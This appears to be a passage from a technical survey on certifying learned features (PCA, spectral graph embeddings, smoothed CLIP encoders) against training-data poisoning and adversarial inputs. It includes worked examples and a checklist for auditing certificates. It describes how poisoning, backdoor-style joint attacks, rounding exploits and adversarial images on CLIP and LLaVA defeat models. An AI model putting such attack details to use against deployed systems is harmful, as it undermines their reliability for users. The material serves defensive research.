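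A fixed-input certificate alone implies nothing about adversarial inputs. The feature sin(1000x) ignores the training data, so its fixed-input certificate is 0 even if an attacker replaces the whole dataset. Moving the input from 0 to 0.0016 still raises the feature from 0 to almost 1.

Robustness to adversarial inputs doesn't imply robustness to poisoning either. A PCA projection never lengthens a vector, so moving an input by τ moves its projection by at most τ. But if the last singular value PCA keeps is 10 and the next is 9.9, then by the exact formula a total budget of 0.1/√2 = 0.071 is enough to turn the subspace by 90 degrees. With 100 training points, that is a movement of 0.007 per point. An unchanged input of length 1 along the old last direction then has a projection of length 0 instead of 1.

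### Moving the training data and the input together

A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the input. For PCA, a bound on the combined effect takes one line. Let Π and Π′ be the projections that PCA learns from the clean and poisoned data, and let x′ be within τ of x in ℓq norm. Adding and subtracting Π′x gives

‖Πx − Π′x′‖ ≤ ‖Π − Π′‖·‖x‖ + ‖Π′‖q→2·τ.

The factor ‖Π − Π′‖ is the sine of the largest principal angle, which the earlier PCA certificates bound. The other factor is the robustness parameter κ of the poisoned projection.

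In the four-point example, the first attack turns the principal direction by 22.5 degrees, whose sine is 0.383. If the attacker also moves the input (0, 1) to (0.5, 1), then ‖x‖ = 1 and τ = 0.5, so the bound is 0.383 + 0.5 = 0.88. The projection moves from the origin to a point 0.84 away. For Euclidean perturbations in the plane, some inputs attain the bound exactly. This is because Π − Π′ multiplies the length of every vector by the same sine, and an adversary can move these inputs so that the resulting change in the projection points the same way as the change from the training attack.

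Only the training term grows with the length of the input. In the earlier case with 100 points, σₙ = 10 and a budget of 1, the worst-case sine was 0.1. If an input of length 5 moves by 0.1, its projection therefore changes by at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

The κ of the poisoned projection is unknown before an attack, but it exceeds the clean κ by at most the sine times d^(1/2 − 1/q). Suppose the inputs have 1,024 coordinates, the clean κ is 20 for ℓ∞ perturbations, and the sine is at most 0.1. Then the poisoned κ is at most 20 + 32 × 0.1 = 23.2. For an input of length 10 and a change of at most 0.01 per coordinate, the joint bound is 0.1 × 10 + 23.2 × 0.01 ≈ 1.23.

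Separate guarantees against poisoning and adversarial inputs don't imply a joint guarantee without such a calculation. Taheri and colleagues use their barrier method against both, but they set one perturbation to zero while they certify the other. In the four-point example, if a classifier thresholds the feature at 0.6, neither perturbation alone changes the label of the input (0, 1). The training attack raises the feature to 0.38, and the input change raises it to 0.5. Together they raise it to 0.84, which changes the label.

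### One parameter for both kinds of attack

The test-time sensitivity of a projection is exactly κτ. An adversary can reach this value around every input, as Awasthi and colleagues point out, so no input is safer than any other.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, κ is at least √r, where r is the dimension of the subspace. This is because the average of ‖Πz‖² over random sign vectors z is the trace of Π, which equals r, so at least one sign vector has ‖Πz‖² ≥ r. For the 200-dimensional CIFAR-10 projections in the first section, κ is therefore at least 14.1. The measured values of 19 to 21 are well below the maximum of 32.

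But Awasthi and colleagues measured these values after a discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Their ℓ∞ limit therefore applies to each wave's coefficient, whereas most work on adversarial images limits the change to each pixel. Brightening every pixel by τ changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 32τ. If the subspace contains the uniform image, the projection preserves this entire change, so κ for pixel changes is exactly 32, the worst possible value, and the whole advantage is lost. Overall brightness accounts for much of the variation between photographs, so a subspace that captures 99 percent of the signal probably comes close to containing the uniform image.

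Their result on poisoned training data uses the same parameter. Suppose every training point has length one, some projection with parameter κ leaves only a fraction ν of the data's squared length unexplained, and an attacker moves every point by up to ε in ℓq norm. Their algorithm first solves a convex problem to remove noise from the data, then computes a robust version of PCA. With the free parameter in their theorem set to εκ, the resulting projection leaves at most a constant times (ν + εκ) of the clean data unexplained, and its robustness parameter is at most a constant times κ. The damage from poisoning and from an adversarial input therefore both scale with κ times the distance moved.

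The poisoning half of this result concerns reconstruction error, not the angle by which the subspace turns. In the example with singular values 10 and 9.9, swapping one direction for the other turns the subspace by 90 degrees but raises the squared reconstruction error by only 100 − 98.01 = 1.99. A low κ therefore doesn't protect a frozen classifier that was trained on the old features, and a guarantee for that classifier still depends on the eigengap.

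### From feature changes to labels

The margin rule from the first section also works with the joint bound. For frozen weights of length 2 and the bound of 1.23 from the example above, the label stays the same if the clean score exceeds 2.46 in absolute value.

If the classifier also retrains on the poisoned features, its weights change too. Write f and w for the clean features and weights, and f′ and w′ for the attacked ones. Without an intercept, the score changes by

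|w′·f′ − w·f| ≤ ‖w‖·‖f′ − f‖ + ‖w′ − w‖·‖f′‖.

In the section on neural encoders, the logistic regression's clean weights had length 4 and could move by at most 0.2, and its features had length at most 1. If poisoning and an adversarial input together change the features at x by at most 0.05, the score changes by at most 4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4.

If a linear classifier acts directly on the input and its weight vector w has Euclidean length 1, an adversary who can change each coordinate by up to τ can shift the score by up to ‖w‖₁τ. Awasthi and colleagues point out that for Gaussian inputs, a robust classifier therefore needs ‖w‖₁ to be at most on the order of 1/τ. Suppose the input has 1,024 independent standard normal coordinates, the classifier has no intercept, and τ = 0.1. The adversary can change the classifier's prediction on 99.9 percent of inputs if the weights are spread evenly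 over all coordinates (‖w‖₁ = 32), but on only 16 percent if they are spread evenly over four (‖w‖₁ = 2).

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the parameter κ equals the largest ℓ₁ norm of any unit vector in the subspace. So every linear classifier with a unit weight vector on the projected features has a sensitivity of at most κτ, and at least one reaches that bound.

### Adding the new input to the graph

Garg and colleagues extend their graph features to a new input x by adding it to the graph as an extra node, joining it to every training point within distance T, and recomputing the second eigenvector. The feature f(x) is the new node's entry in this eigenvector. They choose the eigenvector's sign so that its entries for the n training points match the original eigenvector as closely as possible.

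This construction turns the in-sample argument into a test-time guarantee. When an adversary moves x by at most τ, only the edges at x can change, and only those to training points at distances between T − τ and T + τ. Two graphs therefore bracket every attack, as in Theorem 1. With λᵢ⁻(x) and λᵢ⁺(x) for their eigenvalues, Theorem 3 bounds the change in f(x) by

δₓ = 6√2 · √((λ₂⁺(x) − λ₂⁻(x)) / (λ₃⁻(x) − λ₂⁻(x))).

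The theorem's guarantee holds for all but 5 percent of inputs, with probability 0.95 over the choice of training set. It requires a large training set and a small average of 1/(λ₃ − λ₂), where λ₂ and λ₃ are eigenvalues of the training graph's Laplacian. With the constants in the proof, this average must be below about 5 × 10⁻⁶. No eigenvalue of the Laplacian exceeds the number of points, so the training set must have at least about 200,000 points.

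An operator can avoid that condition because it only ensures that the signs are consistent. The proof also shows that, for a single input x, f(x) changes by at most δₓ if the training part of the new eigenvector has an inner product above 0.71 with the original eigenvector. Anyone can compute this inner product for a given input, and the guarantee then involves no probability.

The constant 6√2 is also three times larger than necessary. Garg and colleagues first prove a bound with the constant 2√2 up to sign, then triple it in case the signs chosen before and after the attack disagree. Their proof shows that when the signs disagree, the two eigenvectors are at least 0.76 apart whichever signs one picks. A bound below 0.76 up to sign therefore rules out a disagreement, so tripling it is unnecessary. If the bound is 0.76 or more, tripling it gives more than 2, which is vacuous because an entry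 of a unit vector can't change by more than 2.

Even so, the bound is weak for a single input, because it allows the eigenvector's entire change to occur in one entry. Suppose the training set consists of two cliques of 5,000 points, and x is close to every point of one clique but could gain up to c edges to the other. The typical feature size is 0.01, and the published δₓ is below this only if c is at most 17. Removing the factor of three raises the limit to 156, and adding angles instead of distances, as in the section on graph features, raises it to 312. With 312 cross edges, the actual feature shrinks by only about 12 percent, and its sign doesn't change until x has more neighbours in the other clique than in its own.

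Theorem 1 can also cover simultaneous attacks on the training data and the input. One can apply it to the n + 1 points that include x, allowing each to move by up to ε. The certificate bounds the change in all n + 1 entries together, so it also bounds the change at x. The guarantee is up to sign, which is enough if the classifier is retrained on the new features. However, each new input requires another eigenvector computation.

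### Concentric spheres

Garg and colleagues apply the construction to a dataset that Gilmer and colleagues designed to be hard for robust classifiers. Its points lie on two concentric spheres in d dimensions, with radii 1 and R > 1, and are labelled by sphere. Neural networks with standard architectures were very hard to make robust on this dataset for large d. Nearest-neighbour classification also fails, because in high dimensions a point on the outer sphere is usually closer to the inner sphere's points than to other outer points.

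The graph features rely on the same geometry. When d is large, two random points on spheres of radii a and b are almost always about √(a² + b²) apart. For R = 1.3, the distance is about 1.41 between two inner points, 1.64 between an inner and an outer point, and 1.84 between two outer points. Garg and colleagues set τ = (R − 1)/8 = 0.0375 and T = √2 + 2τ = 1.49, so the inner points form one connected group and each outer point is isolated.

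With N training points on each sphere, this graph has N + 1 connected components, so its N + 1 smallest eigenvalues are zero. The method takes the corresponding eigenvectors, appends a 0 to each for the new input, and projects them onto the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero in the graph that includes the input. The features are the projected entries at the new input. An outer input is isolated, so its entries stay at 0. An inner input joins the inner group, and the projection replaces its entries with that group's averages. All outer inputs therefore share one feature vector, and all inner inputs share another.

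Moving an input by τ changes which points it joins for only a small fraction of inputs, on the order of N times a quantity that shrinks exponentially with d. For all other inputs, Theorem 5 certifies a feature change of exactly 0. A linear classifier on these features then makes almost no errors, with or without an adversary.

The proof needs a large dimension d because it requires every pair of inner training points to be within √2 + τ of each other. For R = 1.3 and 1,000 points per sphere, this takes about 10,000 dimensions. But the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero depend only on which points are connected, directly or indirectly, so the inner points don't all have to be neighbours. With this weaker requirement, about 1,500 dimensions are enough for fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs to fail.

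The distances in the proof also allow for poisoning. If every training point and the input each move by up to τ/2, no distance changes by more than τ, and the graph stays the same. The joint certificate is then 0 as well. Here, the training-data certificate and the test-time certificate follow from the same fact about the data.

### Experiments on handwritten digits

The spheres are an ideal case, so Garg and colleagues also tested their features on MNIST. They built a graph on 11,000 images, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, and used 20 eigenvectors as features for a linear classifier. One version of the graph joined images within distance 9, and the other joined every pair with weight exp(−0.1 × distance²), which is 0.08 at distance 5 and 0.0003 at distance 9. For comparison, they trained a neural network with 200 hidden units on adversarial images.

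The weighted version was more accurate than the neural network once the perturbations were large enough, and it also beat the unweighted version. But the attack favoured the spectral features. Garg and colleagues made the adversarial images by attacking the neural network and then tested the spectral classifiers on the same images, because computing gradients through the distances and eigenvectors takes too much computation. The spectral classifiers therefore faced only a transfer attack. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might lower the spectral results, and they call the experiments a proof of concept.

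In their other experiment, they tested whether the spectral bound predicts how robust a neural network can become. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, they took 5,000 images, trained a network with 50 hidden units on adversarial examples, and measured its error when an adversary could move each test image by 1 in Euclidean distance. They also computed the spectral ratio for the same images from two graphs. The sparser graph used the smallest threshold at which every image had a neighbour, and the other used a threshold 2 higher.

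With one outlier removed, the correlation between the bound and the error was 0.52, so the bound accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in error across the remaining 44 pairs. These pairs aren't independent, since each digit appears in up to nine of them, so they provide weaker evidence than 44 separate datasets would. The bound also isn't a certificate for these data, because Theorem 1 needs thresholds 4 apart for points that move by 1 and doesn't apply to the normalized Laplacian that the experiment used. The result supports a looser claim, that datasets with well-separated graphs tend to allow more robust classifiers.

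### Comparing input and output graphs

*SPADE* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021) uses graphs to score trained models, and needs only a sample of inputs and the model's outputs for them. It builds one graph joining each input to its k nearest inputs and another joining each output to its k nearest outputs. If L_X and L_Y are the Laplacians of the input and output graphs, the score is the largest value of vᵀL_Xv / vᵀL_Yv over all nonconstant vectors v, where v assigns a number to each sample point. A high score means that some v differs a lot between neighbouring inputs but little between neighbouring outputs, which happens when the model sends nearby inputs to distant parts of the output graph.

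Resistance distance treats every edge in a graph as an electrical resistor and measures the resistance between two nodes. For any pair of sampled points, the resistance distance in the output graph is provably at most the score times the resistance distance in the input graph. With k = 10, the score fell from 42 to 33 on MNIST as the perturbation used in adversarial training rose from 0 to 0.3, and from 432 to 79 on CIFAR-10 as it rose from 0 to 2. However, on MNIST, the score failed to rank the models correctly when k was below 10.

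This bound doesn't certify anything about adversarial inputs, because an adversarial input isn't in the sample. Consider the function x + sin(1000x) on inputs at multiples of π/1000. The sine is zero at every sampled input, so the outputs equal the inputs, the two graphs coincide, and the score is 1. But moving a sampled input by 0.0016 changes the output by about 1. The score is more useful as a diagnostic. Cheng and colleagues computed a score for each training image and used larger perturbations in adversarial training for the most fragile ones. Under their strongest MNIST attack, accuracy was 88 percent, compared with 83 percent when they assigned the perturbation sizes at random.

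### Averaging an encoder's features over input noise

The certificate in *Feature-Space Smoothing* depends on how stable the original encoder is under noise. Write f for that encoder, whose feature vectors have length one, and f̂ for its average over Gaussian input noise of scale σ. The method first computes the score

S = ½(1 + the average cosine similarity between f(x + noise) and f(x)).

If Φ⁻¹(S) > τ/σ, every x′ within a Euclidean distance τ of x satisfies

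cos(f̂(x′), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − τ/σ) − 1.

The bound compares the smoothed feature of the adversarial input, f̂(x′), with the unsmoothed feature of the clean input, f(x). The proof needs little beyond the comparison of Gaussians in the section on noise. S is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so if the centre of the noise moves by τ, the new average is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − τ/σ). This gives a lower bound on the inner product of f̂(x′) and f(x). Since f̂(x′) is an average of unit vectors, its length is at most one, so dividing by that length cannot lower a positive inner product.

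For S = 0.95, σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.25, the certified similarity is 0.75. With the same S and σ, it stays above 0.5 for τ up to 0.485. The operator estimates S from a sample of noisy copies. The paper's certification experiments used 10,000 per image.

Ordinary encoders are not very stable under noise, so the paper adds a denoising network before the frozen encoder and a small correction network after it. On 2,500 ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.5, this raised the average radius within which the similarity stays above 0.5 from 0.101 to 0.455 for CLIP, and from 0.009 to 0.363 for EVA-CLIP, another image encoder. These radii are small for images. On a 224 × 224 colour image with values between 0 and 1, a Euclidean distance of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about a third of one grey level.

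Attacks suggest that the true radii are larger than the certified ones. At τ = 1, where the certificate guarantees almost nothing, the stronger of two attacks failed to bring the similarity down to 0.5 on any CLIP image. It succeeded on 42 percent of them at τ = 4 and on 95 percent at τ = 8. The attacks had full access to the encoder and both added networks, and they targeted the same similarity that the theorem bounds. Much of the gap between certificate and attack is therefore probably due to the certificate being too conservative, though a better attack could narrow the gap by succeeding at smaller τ.

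The paper also converts feature similarity into labels. Suppose a classifier compares the feature vector with one unit vector per class and picks the closest. The boundary between the winning class y and a rival k is the set of vectors equally similar to both. If the clean similarities are a_y and a_k, and the two class vectors have similarity ρ, then the label can't switch to k as long as the feature's cosine similarity to its clean value stays above

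γ = √(1 − (a_y − a_k)² / (2(1 − ρ))).

For example, an image might have similarity 0.30 with its best caption and 0.25 with a rival, and the two captions might have similarity 0.8 with each other. Then γ is 0.997, and the feature vector may turn by at most 4.5 degrees. For well-separated classes with a_y = 0.9, a_k = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, γ is 0.80 and the vector may turn by up to 37 degrees. The table gives the results for CLIP with the added networks and σ = 0.5.

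| Share certified for CLIP | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity above 0.5 | 94.3% | 37.2% |
| Correct label among 50 ImageNet classes | 79.0% | 72.6% |
| Correct best caption on the COCO dataset | 4.4% | 3.6% |

ImageNet labels remain certifiable at distances where most feature certificates have failed, because a feature can move far without crossing a decision boundary. The label certificates apply to the output of a classification layer trained on the features, so the first two rows describe slightly different vectors. The captions have very small margins, and few of them remain certifiable. Ordinary randomized smoothing of the classifier gave almost the same ImageNet results, 73.3 percent at τ = 0.5, but its certificate covers only that classifier.

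For models that generate text about images, the guarantee covers only the image encoder. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certifying the whole chain, including text generation, remains difficult. *Feature-Space Smoothing* tests text generation with attacks instead of certifying it. With a smoothed encoder, LLaVA-1.5-7B classified 85 percent of attacked images correctly, compared with 8 percent without smoothing. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, a Euclidean distance of up to 24 on a 224 × 224 colour image. That distance is far larger than any certified radius in the paper, so the improvement is empirical.

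If an attacker has poisoned the encoder, the smoothing certificate still holds, but it only guarantees that the adversarial input's feature is close to the poisoned encoder's feature for the clean input. A training-data certificate for that fixed input limits how far poisoning can have moved that feature, and the two limits can be added as angles. Suppose smoothing certifies a similarity of 0.75 for the deployed encoder, an angle of about 41 degrees, and the training-data certificate limits the change in the clean input's unsmoothed feature to 0.1, or about 6 degrees. The adversarial feature is then within about 47 degrees of the feature a cleanly trained encoder would give the clean input. For an encoder the size of CLIP, the training-data certificate would have to come from one of the methods that treat training as a black box.

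## Checking a claimed certificate

A training-data certificate can be false even when the theorem behind it is correct, because the data or the program that learned the features may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. A reviewer can check for such mismatches in the order below, which starts with the faults that make later checks pointless.

### Which dataset the numbers come from

An operator who worries about poisoning usually has only one dataset, which may already be poisoned. If the attacker moved every point by at most ε, the clean dataset lies within ε of the operator's dataset, so a bound that holds for every dataset within that distance also covers the clean one. Theorem 1 of Garg and colleagues gives such a bound, because all its eigenvalues come from one dataset and the other may be any dataset within ε of it.

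This symmetry fails when the attacker adds records. The clean dataset is then smaller than the one in hand, so the perturbation set has to include removals. Sosnin and colleagues' version for unbounded attacks allows both additions and removals. Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm instead takes the clean data as input and bounds the harm from points added later. A developer can use this to test a defence on a trusted benchmark, but it gives no bound for a dataset that may already contain poison.

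The fault usually appears as a "clean", "true" or "population" quantity in the formula, with no explanation of how to compute it. For example, the poisoning guarantee of Awasthi and colleagues depends on how well some robust projection fits the clean data, which the operator cannot measure. They also prove a version that measures the error in spectral norm, which is more informative. If the clean data have a good robust projection, the algorithm either finds one or proves that the attacker changed the data substantially.

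For PCA, the exact formula also works with the singular values of the data in hand, but it then bounds the angle between the learned subspace and the one the clean data would have given. Suppose those values are 10 and 6 on either side of the cut, and the total budget is 1. The clean subspace is then within 10.6 degrees of the learned one. A different attack with the same budget might still turn the clean subspace further. The clean singular values might be 9.29 and 6.71, and some attack on such data turns the subspace by 16.7 degrees.

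A bound that uses only one matrix's eigengap also needs the right constant. Yu and colleagues found published work that applied the Davis–Kahan theorem with the clean eigengap alone, without justification. Suppose the clean matrix has 3 and 1 on its diagonal, and the perturbed one has 1.99 and 2. The change has spectral norm 1.01 and the clean eigengap is 2, so the unjustified bound on the sine of the angle between the leading eigenvectors is 0.505. But the leading eigenvector has turned by 90 degrees, so the sine is 1. The factor of 2 in the theorem of Yu and colleagues, which Tran and Vu also include, raises the bound to 1.01, which is true but vacuous because a sine can't exceed 1.

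### Steps that depend on the data

Most theorems certify one step, such as an eigenvector calculation with a given threshold, but the full program also uses the same data to make other choices. In the digit-pair experiment, Garg and colleagues set the lower threshold just high enough for every image to have a neighbour. Choosing the threshold this way could make a certificate false, because Theorem 1 assumes that the threshold T stays fixed when the points move.

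For the points 0, 1, 1.75 and 2.5 on a line, every point has a neighbour once the threshold reaches 1. If the sparser graph uses this threshold and ε = 0.1, then T − 2ε = 1, T = 1.2 and T + 2ε = 1.4. No two points are more than 1 but at most 1.4 apart, so the graphs at thresholds 1 and 1.4 are the same chain of four points, and Theorem 1 gives δ = 0.

Suppose the attacker moves the points to −0.1, 1.1, 1.75 and 2.4. The first point's nearest neighbour is now 1.2 away, so a program that recomputes the threshold gets T = 1.4. The second and fourth points are 1.3 apart, so they gain an edge that they would not have at T = 1.2. The feature vector moves a distance of 0.42, from (−0.65, −0.27, 0.27, 0.65) to (−0.82, 0, 0.41, 0.41).

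A valid certificate must also account for changes in the threshold. No point's distance to its nearest neighbour can change by more than 2ε, so T changes by at most 2ε, and the graphs with thresholds T − 4ε and T + 4ε bracket every graph the perturbation can produce. Here those thresholds are 0.8 and 1.6, the ratio r is 1, and the bound is vacuous. It is better to choose T in advance, or from separate data that the attacker cannot access.

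Other common steps need the same treatment:

- **Centring** costs little. If every point moves by at most ε, so does the mean, and the centred points move by at most 2ε. A total budget doesn't grow at all.
- **Scaling** can cost more. Suppose half the values of one measurement lie 0.05 above the mean and half lie 0.05 below it. An attacker who pulls each value in by 0.01 lowers the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.04. An unchanged input 0.1 above the mean then goes from 2 to 2.5 after scaling.
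- **Removing duplicates** can turn a small move into a deletion. If the program deletes one of any two points less than 0.5 apart, it keeps both points of a pair at distance 0.51 until each moves 0.01 towards the other.
- **Choosing the dimension** can change the length of the feature vector. In the four-point PCA example, the first direction explains exactly 80 percent of the spread. A rule that keeps enough directions to explain 80 percent keeps one, but it keeps two after the slightest outward move of the vertical points.
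- **Early stopping** lets the attacker influence the number of training steps, which Sosnin and colleagues assume is fixed. In the one-weight model, an attacker who can make training stop anywhere between steps 10 and 20, instead of at step 10, raises the top of the weight's true range from 0.849 to 0.998.

Differential privacy has the same problem. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) analyses programs that prepare the data without privacy protection before a private algorithm uses them. Its bound on the privacy loss depends on the number of other records that change when one record does, multiplied by the furthest that any of them moves. The paper also cites an attack that exploited the removal of duplicates and made the measured privacy parameter more than five times worse.

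Counting the affected records matters for feature certificates too. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 records are missing a value that lies between 0 and 1, and the program fills each gap with the mean of the other 9,000. Replacing one record can move that mean by 1/9,000, which adds only √1,000/9,000 ≈ 0.0035 to a total budget but changes up to 1,001 records. If the program fills the gaps before it splits the data, a partition certificate for one altered record no longer holds.

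To find such steps, a reviewer can run the whole program, from raw files to features, on two slightly different datasets and compare every threshold, scale, record count and number of steps. The proof has to account for anything that differs. A step that shows no difference in this test may still depend on the data, so the reviewer also has to read the code.

### Seeds, batch order and rounding

If two runs on the same data give different features, either the certificate has to cover that difference or the procedure has to remove it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), which describes a voting defence, removes it by sorting the images in each part of the training set by their pixel values before training, and by setting the random seed from the part's number. Each model then depends only on which examples are in its part.

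Sorting by content would invalidate an interval certificate. If most images have a first pixel of 0, raising that pixel slightly in one image can send it to the end of the list. Every later image then moves up one place, which changes the contents of many batches. The voting defence tolerates this because it already counts every part with an altered example as lost. Interval methods need an order that the attacker cannot influence, such as order by record number.

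The seed can be public for interval methods, but it should be secret for smoothing with a finite number of runs. The formula for the sampling error assumes that the noise is independent of the data, and an attacker who knows the seed could pick a dataset for which the resulting noise draws are misleading.

Rounding can also break a guarantee proved for real numbers. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial inputs just inside certified radii. When they measured distances in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, they succeeded more than 50 percent of the time on random linear classifiers and up to 15 percent of the time on an MNIST neural network. The rates were lower, but not zero, when they required the true distance to be within the radius. Subtracting a small constant from the radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error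 depends on the number of features and operations, and some attacks still worked after a reduction of 0.1. Jin et al. recommend interval arithmetic that accounts for rounding at each step.

Loose certificates are less vulnerable to rounding errors. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), rounding can falsify a certified prediction only if the errors exceed the slack in the check plus the amount by which the check overestimates the true change. Both amounts are small when the bounds are tight, so tight certificates need the most care.

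The square root in Theorem 1 also magnifies rounding errors. Suppose a program prints the same value for λ₂⁺ and λ₂⁻, but their difference is accurate only to within 10⁻⁵, and the eigengap is 100. The certified change is then 2√2 · √(10⁻⁷) = 0.0009 rather than 0.

### Whether the classifier can use the alignment

Many bounds hold only "up to" a sign, a rotation or an invertible matrix M, which the formula may express as a minimum over transformations. A reviewer who sees either form should check whether the classifier was trained before or after the features were relearned, because a classifier trained before then cannot adjust to a rotation.

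In the earlier example with eigenvalues 1 + t, 1 − t and 0, a tiny change rotates the top two eigenvectors by 45 degrees within their plane, and a certificate that measures change only up to rotation is 0. Suppose an input has the features (0.6, −0.8), and a frozen classifier uses the sign of the first feature. After the change, that feature can be (0.6 − 0.8)/√2 = −0.14, so the label flips even though the plane hasn't moved.

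Retraining helps only if the classifier can compensate for the transformation. A linear classifier without a penalty can compensate for any M. A logistic regression that penalizes the length of its weight vector can compensate for rotations but not for every M, and a decision tree that splits on one coordinate at a time cannot compensate for rotations or for M in general.

An operator can keep using the old PCA classifier by also keeping the old basis U. The classifier then receives UᵀΠ′x, the new projection in the old coordinates, with no further alignment needed, and its score changes by at most ‖w‖ sin θ · ‖x‖.

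### Vacuous levels and attacks

A valid certificate may still be useless, so the next check is to compare it with the largest change that could happen anyway.

| What the certificate bounds | Vacuous from |
|---|---|
| One eigenvector feature of length one, up to sign | √2 |
| k orthonormal features, up to rotation | √(2k) |
| k orthonormal features, up to an invertible matrix | √k |
| Largest principal angle | 90° |
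| PCA projection of an unchanged input x | ‖x‖ |
| Feature vector of length at most 1, without alignment | 2 |

According to the third row, the bound in Theorem 2 of Garg and colleagues becomes vacuous once the ratio under its square root reaches 1/8. Someone who compared the bound with √(2k), the level for rotations, would accept ratios up to 1/4.

An attack then gives a lower bound on the worst-case change, and if that bound exceeds the certified one, the certificate is false. The attack has to stay within the perturbation set, rerun the whole program with the same seed, and measure the change with the same alignment. Rerunning only the certified step would miss the fault in the example with the recomputed threshold.

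Random perturbations are a weak test. In that example, if each point moves by a uniformly random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, only about one attempt in 96 adds the extra edge. If each point instead moves the full 0.1 left or right, two of the 16 possible combinations add the edge. Larger datasets have too many combinations to try them all, but an attack should still use most of the allowed distance and target the pairs or directions that weaken the bound most.

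### A specimen certificate

For PCA on 100 points whose fourth and fifth singular values are 10 and 6, a complete statement could read as follows.

> This certificate applies to the file of 100 training points as received, which may already be poisoned. It covers every dataset obtained by moving each point by at most 0.1 in Euclidean distance. The learning procedure is PCA with four components, a number fixed before anyone saw the data, without centring, scaling or removal of duplicates. The feature change is the Euclidean distance between the two projections of the same unchanged input, in input coordinates, so it needs no alignment. For inputs of length at most 5, this change is at most 0.93, whereas two arbitrary projections could differ by up to 5. The bound is deterministic and holds if each computed singular value is accurate to within 0.001. The certificate does not cover added, removed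 or replaced records, inputs changed by an adversary, or a classifier that reads the features in a recomputed basis.
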